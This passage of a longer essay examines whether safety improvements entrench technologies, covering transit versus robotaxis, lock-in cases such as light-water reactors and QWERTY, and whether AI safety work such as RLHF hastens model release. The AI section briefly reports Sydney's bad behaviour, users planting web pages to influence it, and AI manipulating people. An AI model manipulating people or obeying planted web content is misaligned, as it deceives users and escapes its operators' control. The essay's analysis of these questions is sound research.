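These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, which is much weaker under gentler assumptions. If the agency followed Mohring's square-root rule from the same starting point, a *g* of 6 would raise everyone's cost only to 41.6 minutes, and rail would survive until *g* reached about 12.7. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) models the cost of a transit journey as fixed regardless of ridership, so a better car leaves everyone's cost unchanged as long as commuters use both cars and transit. The corridor example also treats all commuters as valuing the car equally, whereas in a real city some would keep taking the train long after others had switched.

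A safety improvement can also backfire in the corridor. Suppose death rates there start the same as in the town, at 5 per billion passenger-kilometres by car and 0.5 by transit, and all journeys are the same length. With 6,000 people on rail, the average death rate is 2.3. If cars become twice as safe and everyone drives, it rises to 2.5, although nobody travels any further. If cars become five times as safe and everyone drives, it falls to 1.0, but it would have fallen to 0.7 if the rail passengers had stayed. Safer cars can therefore backfire much more easily where most people already use transit than in the town, where most travel was by car from the start.

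### Do new roads fill up?

The best-known evidence on road building is *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner. They compared interstate highways and driving in American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003, and found that driving on those highways rose roughly in proportion to the length of their lanes.

Cities might build roads where they expect traffic, so Duranton and Turner also looked at highways whose routes followed a 1947 national plan, old railways or early expeditions. The result held, which strongly supports the part of the paradox in which extra road space fills up.

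This evidence gives weaker support to the rest of the paradox. Much of the new traffic came from residents driving more, trucks, and people moving to the area. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that providing more transit reduced driving. Few people use transit in most American cities, so new roads can draw few passengers away from it. The full paradox is more likely in a city where a busy railway competes with a crowded road.

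Traffic can also send people back to transit. *The Impact of Congestion and Dedicated Lanes on On-Demand Multimodal Transit Systems* (2023) simulates a network of buses and shuttles in which more people choose transit as congestion gets worse, because driving slows down, even though transit does too. For the same reason, a slightly better car can draw some passengers away from rail in the corridor without drawing all of them.

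### What ride-hailing did to transit

Ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft are a closer comparison, since they also let people travel by car without driving. Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt studied 22 American cities and estimate that once these services enter a city, rail ridership falls by 1.29 per cent a year and bus ridership by 1.7 per cent, according to Streetsblog's *Study: Uber and Lyft Caused U.S. Transit Decline* (2019). They attribute a 12.7 per cent fall in San Francisco's bus ridership since 2010 to ride-hailing. If an agency cut service by the same proportion, a 10-minute wait would become about eleven and a half minutes.

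Other things were drawing people away from transit too. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker (2026), in *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument*, notes that car ownership rose in many American cities in the late 2010s, partly because of cheap loans. That makes it harder to tell how much of the decline ride-hailing caused.

UC Davis researchers surveyed ride-hailing passengers in California in 2018 and 2019, asking how they would otherwise have travelled. According to Streetsblog's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), 47 per cent of the trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6 per cent would not otherwise have been made. Transit was the option most often replaced. The researchers, quoted in 48 Hills, warned that transit's loss of riders and revenue "may lead to a cycle of decline".

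The effect may depend on the kind of transit. Streetsblog's *Uber and Lyft Are Cannibalizing Transit in Major American Cities* (2017) reports an earlier survey in which people who took up ride-hailing used buses 6 per cent less and light rail 3 per cent less, but used heavy rail more. Some probably took cars to stations that were too far away to walk to. It is also harder to replace a long train journey with a taxi than a short bus ride.

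Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Substitution or Complement?*, examined nearly 17 million ride-hailing trips in Shanghai in September 2022. They found that 9.22 per cent took passengers to or from transit, and that transit could have replaced another 9.06 per cent. A trip counted as replaceable if, for example, transit would have taken at most 15 minutes longer and required at most two transfers. Under stricter or looser definitions, the replaceable share ranged from 5 to 22 per cent.

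Earlier studies mostly found a less balanced relationship between ride-hailing and transit. In a Chicago study that Jin and colleagues cite, transit could have replaced 45 to 50 per cent of ride-hailing trips, and only about 2 per cent connected with it. In a survey of Santiago, Chile, 37.6 per cent of respondents had used ride-hailing in place of transit and 3.3 per cent in connection with it. Jin and colleagues think the relationship has changed as ride-hailing has matured and Shanghai has expanded its transit. This explanation is uncertain, because better transit near people's homes could have either reduced or increased the number of ride-hailing trips that transit could replace.

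Without ride-hailing, some people making replaceable trips might have taken a taxi or stayed at home instead of using transit. Transit in Shanghai carried nearly four times as many daily trips as ride-hailing, so even if every replaceable trip had come from transit, it would have lost only about 2 per cent of its trips, or 5 per cent under the loosest definition of "replaceable". Ride-hailing seems to have weakened transit in some American cities, but the evidence doesn't show that it started a spiral like the one in the corridor.

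### What robotaxis have done so far

Few people have used robotaxis yet. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports the result of a February survey. In Los Angeles, a USC Schaeffer Center survey found that 5 per cent of residents had used an automated ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with about 28 per cent who had used one with a driver. But Waymo is growing, and gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard.

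Direct evidence of the effect on transit is limited. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services* notes that most studies of automated vehicles were done before the vehicles were widely used and relied on people with little or no experience of them. According to Streetsblog's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026), the review that predicted about 6 per cent more driving also raised the possibility that transit agencies could go bankrupt. But William Riggs, in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that such predictions come mostly from simulations and old travel surveys.

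City ridership figures also don't show whether robotaxis reduce transit ridership. When San Francisco allowed Waymo onto Market Street, its main thoroughfare, in 2025, a statement in the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles to Market Street* described a "continued surge" in the recovery of ridership on Muni, the city's transit service. But ridership can recover from the pandemic and still be lower than it would have been without robotaxis.

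Waymo says that over half of its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transit, but this doesn't show whether they take transit more or less than before they used Waymo. *Undercutting Transit?* (Kaplan and Helveston, 2023) found that transit remained competitive with automated ride-hailing on trips where good transit was available. If this is right, robotaxis threaten poor transit more than good transit.

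Waymo is also trying to connect its service with transit. In September 2026, it announced a rewards programme for the San Francisco Bay Area (*Introducing transit rewards*). Passengers who take a Waymo and public transit within two hours of each other, and pay for both with a linked Visa card, receive $2.85 in credit, the price of a San Francisco bus fare. Waymo is also leasing 40 parking spaces at stations on Caltrain, a regional railway, so that its cars can wait near the trains.

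*Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) reports mixed reactions from local transit advocates. Adina Levin of the group Seamless Bay Area said ride-hailing can help outside city centres, where buses are less frequent, and described taking a train and then an Uber for the last two miles. Cyrus Hall, another advocate, pointed out that two Waymo rides a day to and from Caltrain, at about $15 to $20 each, would be unaffordable for many people even with the credit. Hall also suspects that the programme will give politicians an excuse not to improve transit. If Hall is right, the programme could increase train ridership now and still contribute to entrenchment.

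The advocates' complaint about Market Street involves a different problem. Buses and streetcars share that street with cars, so extra cars can slow them down without taking any of their passengers. In the corridor, rail has its own tracks, but a bus sharing the road with cars would lose both speed and frequency as more people drove.

### Automation can help transit too

In the corridor, only cars benefit from automation, but transit agencies can automate their vehicles too. The Streetsblog opinion piece *AVs Can Do More* (2026) says that automated transit vehicles already run on public roads, but that the industry has hardly begun to show agencies how these vehicles would save them money in the near future.

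If they do save money, agencies could run smaller vehicles more often. By Mohring's formula, halving the cost of each run raises the best frequency by 41 per cent. If automation made driving in the corridor more attractive by the equivalent of 6 minutes, but also halved the wait for trains at any given ridership, about 4,200 people would drive and everyone's trip would fall to the equivalent of 35.2 minutes. All the commuters would be better off than they were at the start, even though the same improvement in cars emptied the trains when rail waits were not halved.

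Automated cars might also serve some places better than buses do. In 2025, Pittsburgh's transit agency, facing a 35 per cent budget cut, proposed eliminating 41 bus routes. In *Will Shared Automated Vehicle Services Fill Transit Service Gaps?*, Zainal and Harper (2026) modelled automated cars replacing the city's most expensive routes per passenger outside weekday rush hours. They estimated a net benefit of $3.75 million from replacing the nine most expensive routes and $36.2 million from replacing the 41 most expensive.

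Most of the benefit comes from lower operating costs. In the larger case, 1.79 million car trips replace 150,000 bus runs, about 12 per run, because the model gives each passenger a separate car. The extra traffic makes the overall effects on mobility and public health negative in this case, but not in the smaller one. Zainal and Harper note that their model leaves out new travel that better service would cause, and that little is known about the labour costs of a mature automated service. Their results are good evidence for replacing a nearly empty late-night bus, but much weaker evidence for replacing a busy one.

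### Is transit obsolete?

Some people who work on transport technology go much further and argue that cities should let transit wither because robotaxis will replace it. Walker thinks this argument persuades many people because it matches their experience of living in suburbs, seeing mostly empty buses and enjoying a ride in an automated car.

Walker's main reply is that a dense city has too little room for everyone to travel by car, automated or not. Long journeys across suburbs have the same problem because they depend on a few freeways, which fill up even where local streets are clear. In the corridor, a better car raises *g*, but each thousand drivers still add 5 minutes of traffic.

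Automated cars might eventually use roads more efficiently by driving closer together and braking more smoothly, but the improvement would have to be very large. With *g* at 6, everyone in the corridor could drive at a cost below the original 40 only if each thousand drivers added less than 2.6 minutes, about half as much as before.

Walker also doubts that robotaxis will be cheap enough. Waymo costs about the same as Uber and Lyft, or slightly more. Walker cites an estimate that a hypothetical Tesla robotaxi in New York would cost about $0.66 a mile, compared with $0.34 for transit. If people on low incomes lose their bus, many will still travel by car somehow. A parent who drives a child to school and back makes two round trips a day, twice the driving the child would do alone.

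In *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), the law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley take a position between these two. They agree that robotaxis won't compete in the foreseeable future with New York's Lexington Avenue subway, which runs every two minutes at rush hour. But they point out that many American buses and trains run every half hour or less often, and some are mostly empty. They would let robotaxis replace such lines if governments subsidised robotaxi fares for low-income passengers who had relied on those lines.

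I think Walker's argument about space is decisive for busy routes, while Smith and Wansley are right about many quiet ones. The danger is that people will use the quiet routes to argue against investing in the busy ones. Smith and Wansley say that for over a decade, pundits have cited a self-driving future as a reason to oppose spending on other ways to travel. Transit could therefore lose funding before it loses any passengers to robotaxis.

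### How a city could keep both

Road pricing directly addresses the problem in the corridor, which is that drivers consider their own time in traffic but ignore the delay they cause other drivers and the longer waits they cause rail passengers. If the better car is worth 6 minutes, a toll that commuters dislike as much as 6 extra minutes of travel keeps 4,000 people driving and 6,000 on rail. Counting the toll and the better car's benefit, every commute is still equivalent to 40 minutes of travel. The city also collects revenue worth 2.4 minutes for each of the 10,000 commuters, which it could return to them or spend on more trains.

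Smith and Wansley would ideally charge every form of travel for the costs it imposes on others. If that isn't possible, their fallbacks, in order of preference, are to charge all motor vehicles, only fleets, only automated vehicles or, as a last resort, only robotaxis. Charging only robotaxis would encourage people to use private cars instead, with no benefit to transit. San Francisco's tax on ride-hailing and robotaxi trips has this weakness. It is also small, adding 30 cents to a $20 ride at the 1.5 per cent rate for electric vehicles.

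Smith and Wansley prefer congestion charges in city centres, demand-based tolls on major roads and market prices for parking. London, Milan, Singapore and Stockholm already have congestion charges. New York introduced one in January 2025, and travel times on the bridges and tunnels leading to lower Manhattan soon fell. They call these results promising but think it is too early to predict the long-term effect.

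Robotaxis could make some of these policies easier to pass. About 92 per cent of American households have a motor vehicle, so charging all drivers is unpopular, but only a few companies run robotaxis. Because robotaxis don't need to park at the kerb between rides, cities could turn some parking spaces into bike lanes or wider pavements. Smith and Wansley warn that new rules will be harder to impose once many people depend on robotaxis.

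Smith and Wansley also want to prevent robotaxi companies from abusing a monopoly. Uber and Lyft can't raise fares too far because passengers can take transit or drive themselves. If robotaxis displace those alternatives, that limit will disappear. Smith and Wansley would keep the market open to new companies, ban contracts that tie passengers to one company, and require fares to be transparent and the same for every rider. If competition still failed, regulators could set fares.

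A city without much transit would also depend on robotaxis in an emergency. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street, some blocking intersections, and the company suspended service until the next day. Smith and Wansley propose requiring companies to keep enough cars available for evacuations and to take part in emergency exercises.

Smith and Wansley recommend acting first where a decision could commit a city to one path for a long time. In the corridor, the toll works only if the city introduces it while people still take the train. Once they have stopped, everyone would keep driving and pay the toll. To bring passengers back, the city would have to run and pay for nearly empty trains until enough people returned. If it guaranteed a wait of no more than 10 minutes, the trip would take even the first passenger 40 minutes by rail, compared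 with 64 by car before any toll, and people would start to return.

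## Why does an improved system become harder to leave?

Once the corridor's trains were empty, no commuter could revive the service by switching back alone. A technology can become hard to leave in a similar way if it improves as more people use it. A popular technology attracts money for further improvements, people who know how to repair it, and products that work with it. Because a safety improvement brings in users, it can help one technology shut out another that would eventually have been better.

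### A race decided by small leads

The best-known model of this process comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Here is an example with invented numbers. People choose one at a time, in random order, between two new technologies, A and B, and keep what they choose. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for the next person.

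At first everyone picks their natural favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each person. But once A leads by 5, its extra users are worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2 points by which half the people prefer B. From then on everyone chooses A. The same happens for B if it gets 5 ahead, so each technology has a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole market.

Now suppose engineers make A safer, which is worth 1 to every user. People who favour B now prefer it by only 1 point, so A needs a lead of just 3. People who favour A prefer it by 3, so B needs a lead of 7. For a random count like this one,

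**Chance that A wins = B's required lead / (A's required lead + B's required lead)**

A's chance is therefore 7/10, or 70 per cent. The effect also depends on when the improvement arrives.

| Position when A becomes safer | A's chance without the improvement | A's chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| B leads by 7 | 0% | 0% |
| B leads by 5 | 0% | 20% |
| B leads by 3 | 20% | 40% |
| Neither leads | 50% | 70% |
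| A leads by 3 | 80% | 100% |

These odds are the same whichever technology would be better once everyone used it. Suppose B would eventually be worth *X* more per user than the original A, but nobody finds this out until B has taken the market. If A becomes safer at the start of the race, later users have a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1, but their chance of gaining *X* falls from 50 to 30 per cent. On average,

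**Change for each later user = 0.7 − 0.2 × *X***

This is negative when *X* is above 3.5, so in this example the safety improvement does net harm only if B's eventual advantage is more than 3.5 times as large as the improvement.

Suppose A wins and gains a 100-user lead. B would then have to improve by more than 49 points to attract even the people who naturally prefer it. Only 1 of those points comes directly from the safety improvement, and the rest come from A's extra users.

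Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, argues that it is hard for governments to keep both road and rail healthy through subsidies, because a small subsidy won't revive whichever has fallen behind and a large one may drive out the other. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users level off. Some technologies even get worse with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out, which leaves room for other sources of electricity.

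### What is special about safety?

Making A cheaper or faster would attract users too. But danger is often the main reason people look for an alternative, so making A safer can end the search before anyone has built a good version of B. Investors may also put more money into A once it is safer, because they expect it to last longer.

Regulators may then write their standards around the improved design, and a very different design could have trouble passing tests that weren't written for it. Engineers who know how to build B also retire or move to other work. In the model, a loss of skills that made B worth 1 less to everyone would shift the odds exactly as much as making A safer by 1.

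Standards can last much longer than the equipment they first applied to. Over half the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart because George Stephenson, who built early British railways, had worked with that width on tramways for horse-drawn coal carts. The economist Puffert reports in *Path Dependence* that many engineers would choose a wider gauge today if starting afresh, but don't think the gains would justify the cost of converting. New trains and track also have to fit those already in use. A safety standard could persist for the same reasons, although safety had nothing to do with Stephenson's choice.

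### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which rely on ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the reaction. But according to NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and heavy-water reactors were another option.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development. As Puffert summarises Cowan's account, engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors. They rushed it into use during the Cold War because showing a peaceful use of nuclear technology was politically more valuable than finding the most efficient design. Each new reactor then gave engineers more experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

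None of the alternatives to light-water reactors has had as much development, so any estimate of how much better they would have been is partly a guess about what decades of further work would have achieved. Cowan argues that there are scientific and engineering reasons to think the alternatives could have been superior with equal development. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* describes light-water reactors as not inherently safe, and argues that dependence on them kept engineers from developing a safer type even after severe accidents. A blog post, *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), goes further and says that light water blocked solutions that were both safer and more economical.

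The light water reactor is good evidence that an early lead can last, but not that safety improvements cause entrenchment, because the design did not gain its lead by becoming safer. It also suggests that a technology can stay dominant despite serious complaints about it. Severe accidents gave engineers a strong reason to want a different reactor, but they knew far more about building light water reactors.

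### Cleaning up at the end of the pipe

Pollution control is a closer test, because its purpose is to make an existing technology less harmful. An "end-of-pipe" device, such as a chimney filter, removes pollution after a process has produced it and leaves the process unchanged. Foray and Grubler (1996) write that environmental policies have largely forced the spread of small improvements of this kind.

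American cars are an example. Equitable Growth (2016) describes how engineers started with a variety of ways to meet the pollution rules of the 1970s. By the 1980s, controlling emissions had become an interesting engineering problem in its own right, and it gave electronics a growing role in the car. This supports the idea that a safety improvement can draw talent and investment into the existing design. But Equitable Growth also finds that car companies probably would not have started tackling air pollution without regulation. If so, the rules may not have diverted them from anything better.

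One alternative was a different engine. Unruh (2000) notes in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that in 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising way to power a car, because it was the noisiest, dirtiest, most complicated and most dangerous option. Cheap fuel and a few chance events helped it become the standard. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study concluding that a steam system for cars could weigh about the same as a petrol one and cost no more to fuel. This is weak evidence that steam would have been better, because the study concerns a possible design and similar fuel costs are little reason to rebuild an industry.

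Driving less was another alternative, and arguably a better one, because it would also have reduced crashes and congestion. Cleaner exhausts reduced only the pollution, so people who objected to the crashes or the traffic had as much reason as before to want an alternative.

Unruh argues that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels because power stations, cars and electricity grids developed together with the companies, rules and subsidies that support them. The cleaner alternatives Unruh considers, renewable energy and much more efficient use of fuel, therefore have to compete with the entire system.

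Energy efficiency measures were clearly better for the climate, but in 2000 researchers still disagreed about their cost. A British government study in 1980 identified cost-effective ways to reduce the country's energy intensity by 20 per cent. After the country had made those savings, a 1990 study found ways to save another 20 per cent. But economic models that assume markets already work efficiently imply that such savings have hidden costs. Unruh acknowledges that systematic research had not settled the question. Even so, the evidence for a better alternative is stronger here than for reactors, because people had already saved money with many of the efficiency measures.

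Carbon capture is an end-of-pipe answer to climate change that collects carbon dioxide from a power station for storage. NS Energy reports that supporters of carbon capture valued it partly because it could cut emissions while keeping coal in use. Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary under George W. Bush, said it could address global warming "without having to make radical overhauls of our existing energy systems".

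Abraham's remark shows why a fix appeals to people who want to keep the existing system, but not that the fix reduced support for replacing it. The Bush administration had already declined to join the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions, so it may have opposed radical change with or without carbon capture. Testing whether the fix itself reduces support for replacement requires comparing similar people who have and have not heard about it.

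Abraham was also talking about a technology still under study. If a promised fix is enough to make a government put off deeper change, the old system can become entrenched before it gets any safer. This is worse than the situation in the invented town, where people never got transit but at least had safer cars.

### Could anyone have avoided it?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that stories about lock-in rarely identify a mistake that anyone could have avoided. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which is the influence of past choices on present ones:

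- **First-degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm, such as always parting your hair on the same side.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but people could not have known this when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** people could have recognised and reached a better outcome at a worthwhile cost, but did not.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a market failure that someone could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis say there are still no convincing examples of it.

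They also challenge a variant of Arthur's model in which everyone has the same preferences. The first ten users of A get 10 each, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten users. The first ten users of B get 4 each, but the payoff rises by 3 with every ten users. Arthur expects each newcomer to choose A, although 100 users would get a total of 1,750 from B and 1,450 from A.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money from later users. On these numbers, a safety improvement worth 1 to each user of A would raise A's total to 1,550, and the owner of B could still afford to offer more.

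That reply requires B to have an owner who can foresee its advantages and collect enough of the benefits. The benefits of safety are often hard to collect. If B is better because it harms fewer pedestrians, or fewer people living near a power station, its owner can't charge those people for the added safety. A could then win even if B were better for society as a whole and everyone knew it.

Liebowitz and Margolis are more persuasive about the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that typists became stuck with QWERTY because typing schools taught it first, even though the later Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, puts it at about 10 per cent. Even that gain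 might not repay the cost of retraining typists.

In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior options lack empirical support in private markets, but add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Governments make many of the decisions about roads, transit, reactors and pollution, so the lack of examples from private markets offers little reassurance about those decisions.

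Britain's small coal wagons may be the missing example of avoidable lock-in. They remained in use until the mid-twentieth century, long after larger ones would have been more efficient. Puffert describes research by Scott, who estimated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. But collieries and other companies owned many of the old wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

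Another researcher, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they suited small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules, so it is uncertain whether the savings would have covered it. Without that estimate, the wagons don't quite meet the standard for third-degree path dependence.

Entrenchment can also do harm without meeting that standard. If a town council honestly fails to foresee that safer cars will make a transit network harder to build later, Liebowitz and Margolis would call the result second-degree path dependence, but the town has still lost the better system. Once people know that an improvement is likely to have this effect, the next council to ignore it can't claim that the effect was unforeseen.

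### How people have left entrenched systems

Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. When customers complained about the playing time, Sony doubled it from one hour to two. Then, in 1977, RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format and could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

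Liebowitz and Margolis treat VHS's win over Betamax as evidence that markets can leave an inferior path. The case does support that claim, but home video was a young market, and most eventual buyers did not yet own a recorder. In Arthur's terms, Betamax's lead was too small for it to win. VHS also had owners and partners who expected to profit from promoting it, which Liebowitz and Margolis's argument requires.

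Electricity is a similar case that involved heavier equipment. Thomas Edison opened a direct-current system in New York in 1882, but direct current could not travel more than about 2 kilometres. Alternating current could travel much further, so companies could build large power stations near their fuel. Edison attacked alternating current as dangerous and persuaded New York State to use it for executions. According to Unruh, alternating current still won and eventually absorbed the direct-current network. Its advantage was large and obvious from the start, unlike B's hidden advantage in the model.

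When a system is older and nobody can profit from replacing it, change may have to come from outside. Britain scrapped its small coal wagons only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, which ended the divided ownership that had kept the wagons in use. Unruh (2002) similarly argues that ending dependence on fossil fuels may require forces from outside the system.

People can also leave because the existing system gets worse. Some farmers control pests partly by encouraging insects that eat them, but chemical pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields can make this impossible. A farmer may then have to spray because the neighbours do. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby, who found that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken this lock-in. By the same logic, an improvement that kept pesticides working could prolong the lock-in.

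Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, raises a related concern about drones that reduce pesticide use. The drones succeed if judged only by how much pesticide lands on a field. But few small farmers can afford them, and Pérez-Ortiz argues that they speed up the shift to large farms growing a single crop, a kind of farming closely tied to heavy pesticide use. To test that argument, researchers would have to track neighbouring farms as well as the fields where the drones fly.

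## Does making AI models safer bring faster or wider release?

Making a technology safer can help it win users from its rivals. For an AI model, safety work may matter even earlier, because it can affect when the company releases the model and to whom. In theory, a lab that weighs capability against risk should release a safer model sooner or more widely. AI companies have now made enough release decisions to provide some evidence of whether they do.

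Safety work could speed up a release by making the model more useful or by removing a reason to hold it back. Often it would do both. In an example from the EA Forum, a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies is not a profitable product. Fixing that fault makes the robot safer and possible to sell.

### Does it matter who uses safety research?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that whether humanity benefits from a technical advance in safety always depends on who uses it. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous AI, for example by writing code. Tools that show how a model works inside also help developers improve it faster. A truthful AI gives truthful answers to someone building an unsafe system.

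Critch also thought that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development. When researchers find a better way to make an AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately in their products and their engineers' own tools. He didn't think faster was always worse, and he was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 because it helped the public come to grips with AI. A delay can also be dangerous if computing power builds up in the meantime and a new system can suddenly use it.

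Few inventions would help no matter who used them, and a tool that some people misuse can still do far more good than harm. One reply to Critch made this point about AI obedience, arguing that research on it probably helps if the main danger is that nobody can get a powerful AI to do what they intend, even though malicious users benefit too.

Critch's claim about speed fits some kinds of safety research better than others. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves the product, but a test that finds a dangerous ability gives the company a reason to wait. Another person who replied to Critch called such tests, and alarming public demonstrations, overwhelmingly positive. Someone else answered that this depends on whether the findings are published, because a company that kept them private could use them to get around a model's safeguards.

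### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, made a more specific argument in November 2025. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. Leaders will probably hold back an AI while it has an unsolved safety problem that they can see.
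2. There are other serious problems that they can't see, and these won't stop them.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.
5. The harm from losing that time can outweigh the good of solving the visible problem.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even make one more likely. Making a hidden problem visible, by contrast, would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

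Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders into releasing a system even if researchers had shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these critics are right, solving a visible problem removes a danger without leading to earlier release.

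It is harder to check whether serious hidden problems exist. When people asked for examples, Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he has tried to explain over the years. They include AI manipulating people, and people's values being corrupted by the power AI gives them. Some of these problems would remain even if AI systems did exactly what their users wanted. Dai doubts that anyone can explain all of them to the people who matter. He suggests it may be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't base big decisions only on the visible ones.

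Even a company that does wait may be waiting for several things, so solving one visible problem brings the release forward only if it was the last obstacle. An earlier release also does little harm if nobody would have used the extra time well. Dai himself thinks researchers and funders tend to neglect the same problems that leaders can't see. If he is right, another year might do little to solve them.

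An invented case shows how much these objections matter. A company will have a powerful model ready in 12 months. Researchers will need 24 months to solve its one visible problem. It also has one hidden problem, which they have a 45 per cent chance of solving within 12 months and a 70 per cent chance of solving within 24. If still unsolved at release, the visible problem does *V* units of harm and the hidden one does *H*. Now suppose extra safety work solves the visible problem in 12 months, and let *w* be the chance that the company would otherwise have waited the full 24. Then

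**Change in expected harm = 0.25 × *w* × *H* − (1 − *w*) × *V***

The first term is the harm from losing a year of work on the hidden problem. The second is the harm the extra work prevents if the company would have gone ahead anyway.

If the two problems are equally harmful, the extra work does net harm only if the company had more than an 80 per cent chance of waiting. The threshold falls to 29 per cent if the hidden problem is ten times as harmful, and to 4 per cent if it is a hundred times as harmful. People who think hidden problems could end humanity and visible ones are mostly embarrassing may therefore accept Dai's argument even if they think companies rarely wait. But the threshold depends just as much on the value of the lost year. If an extra year raised the chance of solving the hidden problem by only 1 percentage point, the threshold for a problem ten times as harmful would be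 91 per cent.

Work on a visible problem can also help with a hidden one. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Researchers may have to align the models they already have before they can learn how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge. In the invented case, if the extra work also raised the chance of solving the hidden problem within 12 months to 70 per cent, it could not do net harm. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

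One commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should not do something straightforwardly good because others will respond badly. The commenter said people could try to prevent the bad response instead. Another replied that researchers who make AI more capable could defend their work the same way, since much of it also does harm only if someone deploys the result carelessly. The first commenter had a different worry, that the usual ways of solving visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example.

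### What did human feedback do for ChatGPT?

Christiano worked on this method of training on people's ratings, known as RLHF, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards harder alignment problems. He thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it failed, and that several more ambitious methods would build on it. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

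Christiano defended his work that month, arguing that RLHF had not been very important commercially. He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the most persistent critic. He said RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier and much less famous model, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also ran on a better underlying model, was free and easy to use, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained only on examples of good conversations would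 have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano then guessed that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF alone brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks, far more than Christiano's position implies.

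Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether RLHF had removed an obstacle to release. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave companies much finer control. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker. If Habryka is right, RLHF is an example of the effect Dai describes, as well as an improvement to the product.

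Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a rough test soon afterwards. It behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, and an outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to influence it by planting pages there. Given these other possible influences, its behaviour is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF alone.

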